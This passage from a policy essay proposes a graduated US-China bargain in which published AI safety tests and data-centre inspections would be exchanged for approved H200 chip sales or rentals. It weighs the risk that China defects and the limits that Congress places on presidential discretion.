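Published conditions would give China the clearest reason to cooperate. The rules since 2022 set terms for individual sales and customers, but they don't tell Beijing what it could do to have the controls lifted. Washington could offer a series of small exchanges:

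1. If China's leading developers publish safety tests for their main models, the United States approves a fixed number of H200s each year.
2. If China then lets inspectors visit its largest data centres, and the United States opens comparable American ones, Chinese companies can rent newer chips.
3. If either country breaks the terms, the next delivery or rental stops.

Each step would be small enough that either country could survive misjudging the other's intentions, as Kydd requires of a useful concession. The conditions would have to concern safety alone. If Washington added demands about tariffs or Taiwan, Beijing would have good reason to think the demands would never end.

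The main weakness of this bargain is that China could take the chips and then stop cooperating. Renting the chips instead of selling them would reduce this risk, because the United States could withdraw them. Congress would have to give the president enough discretion to keep his side of the bargain, but the bills now before it would reduce that discretion. China might also refuse to open its data centres on any terms.
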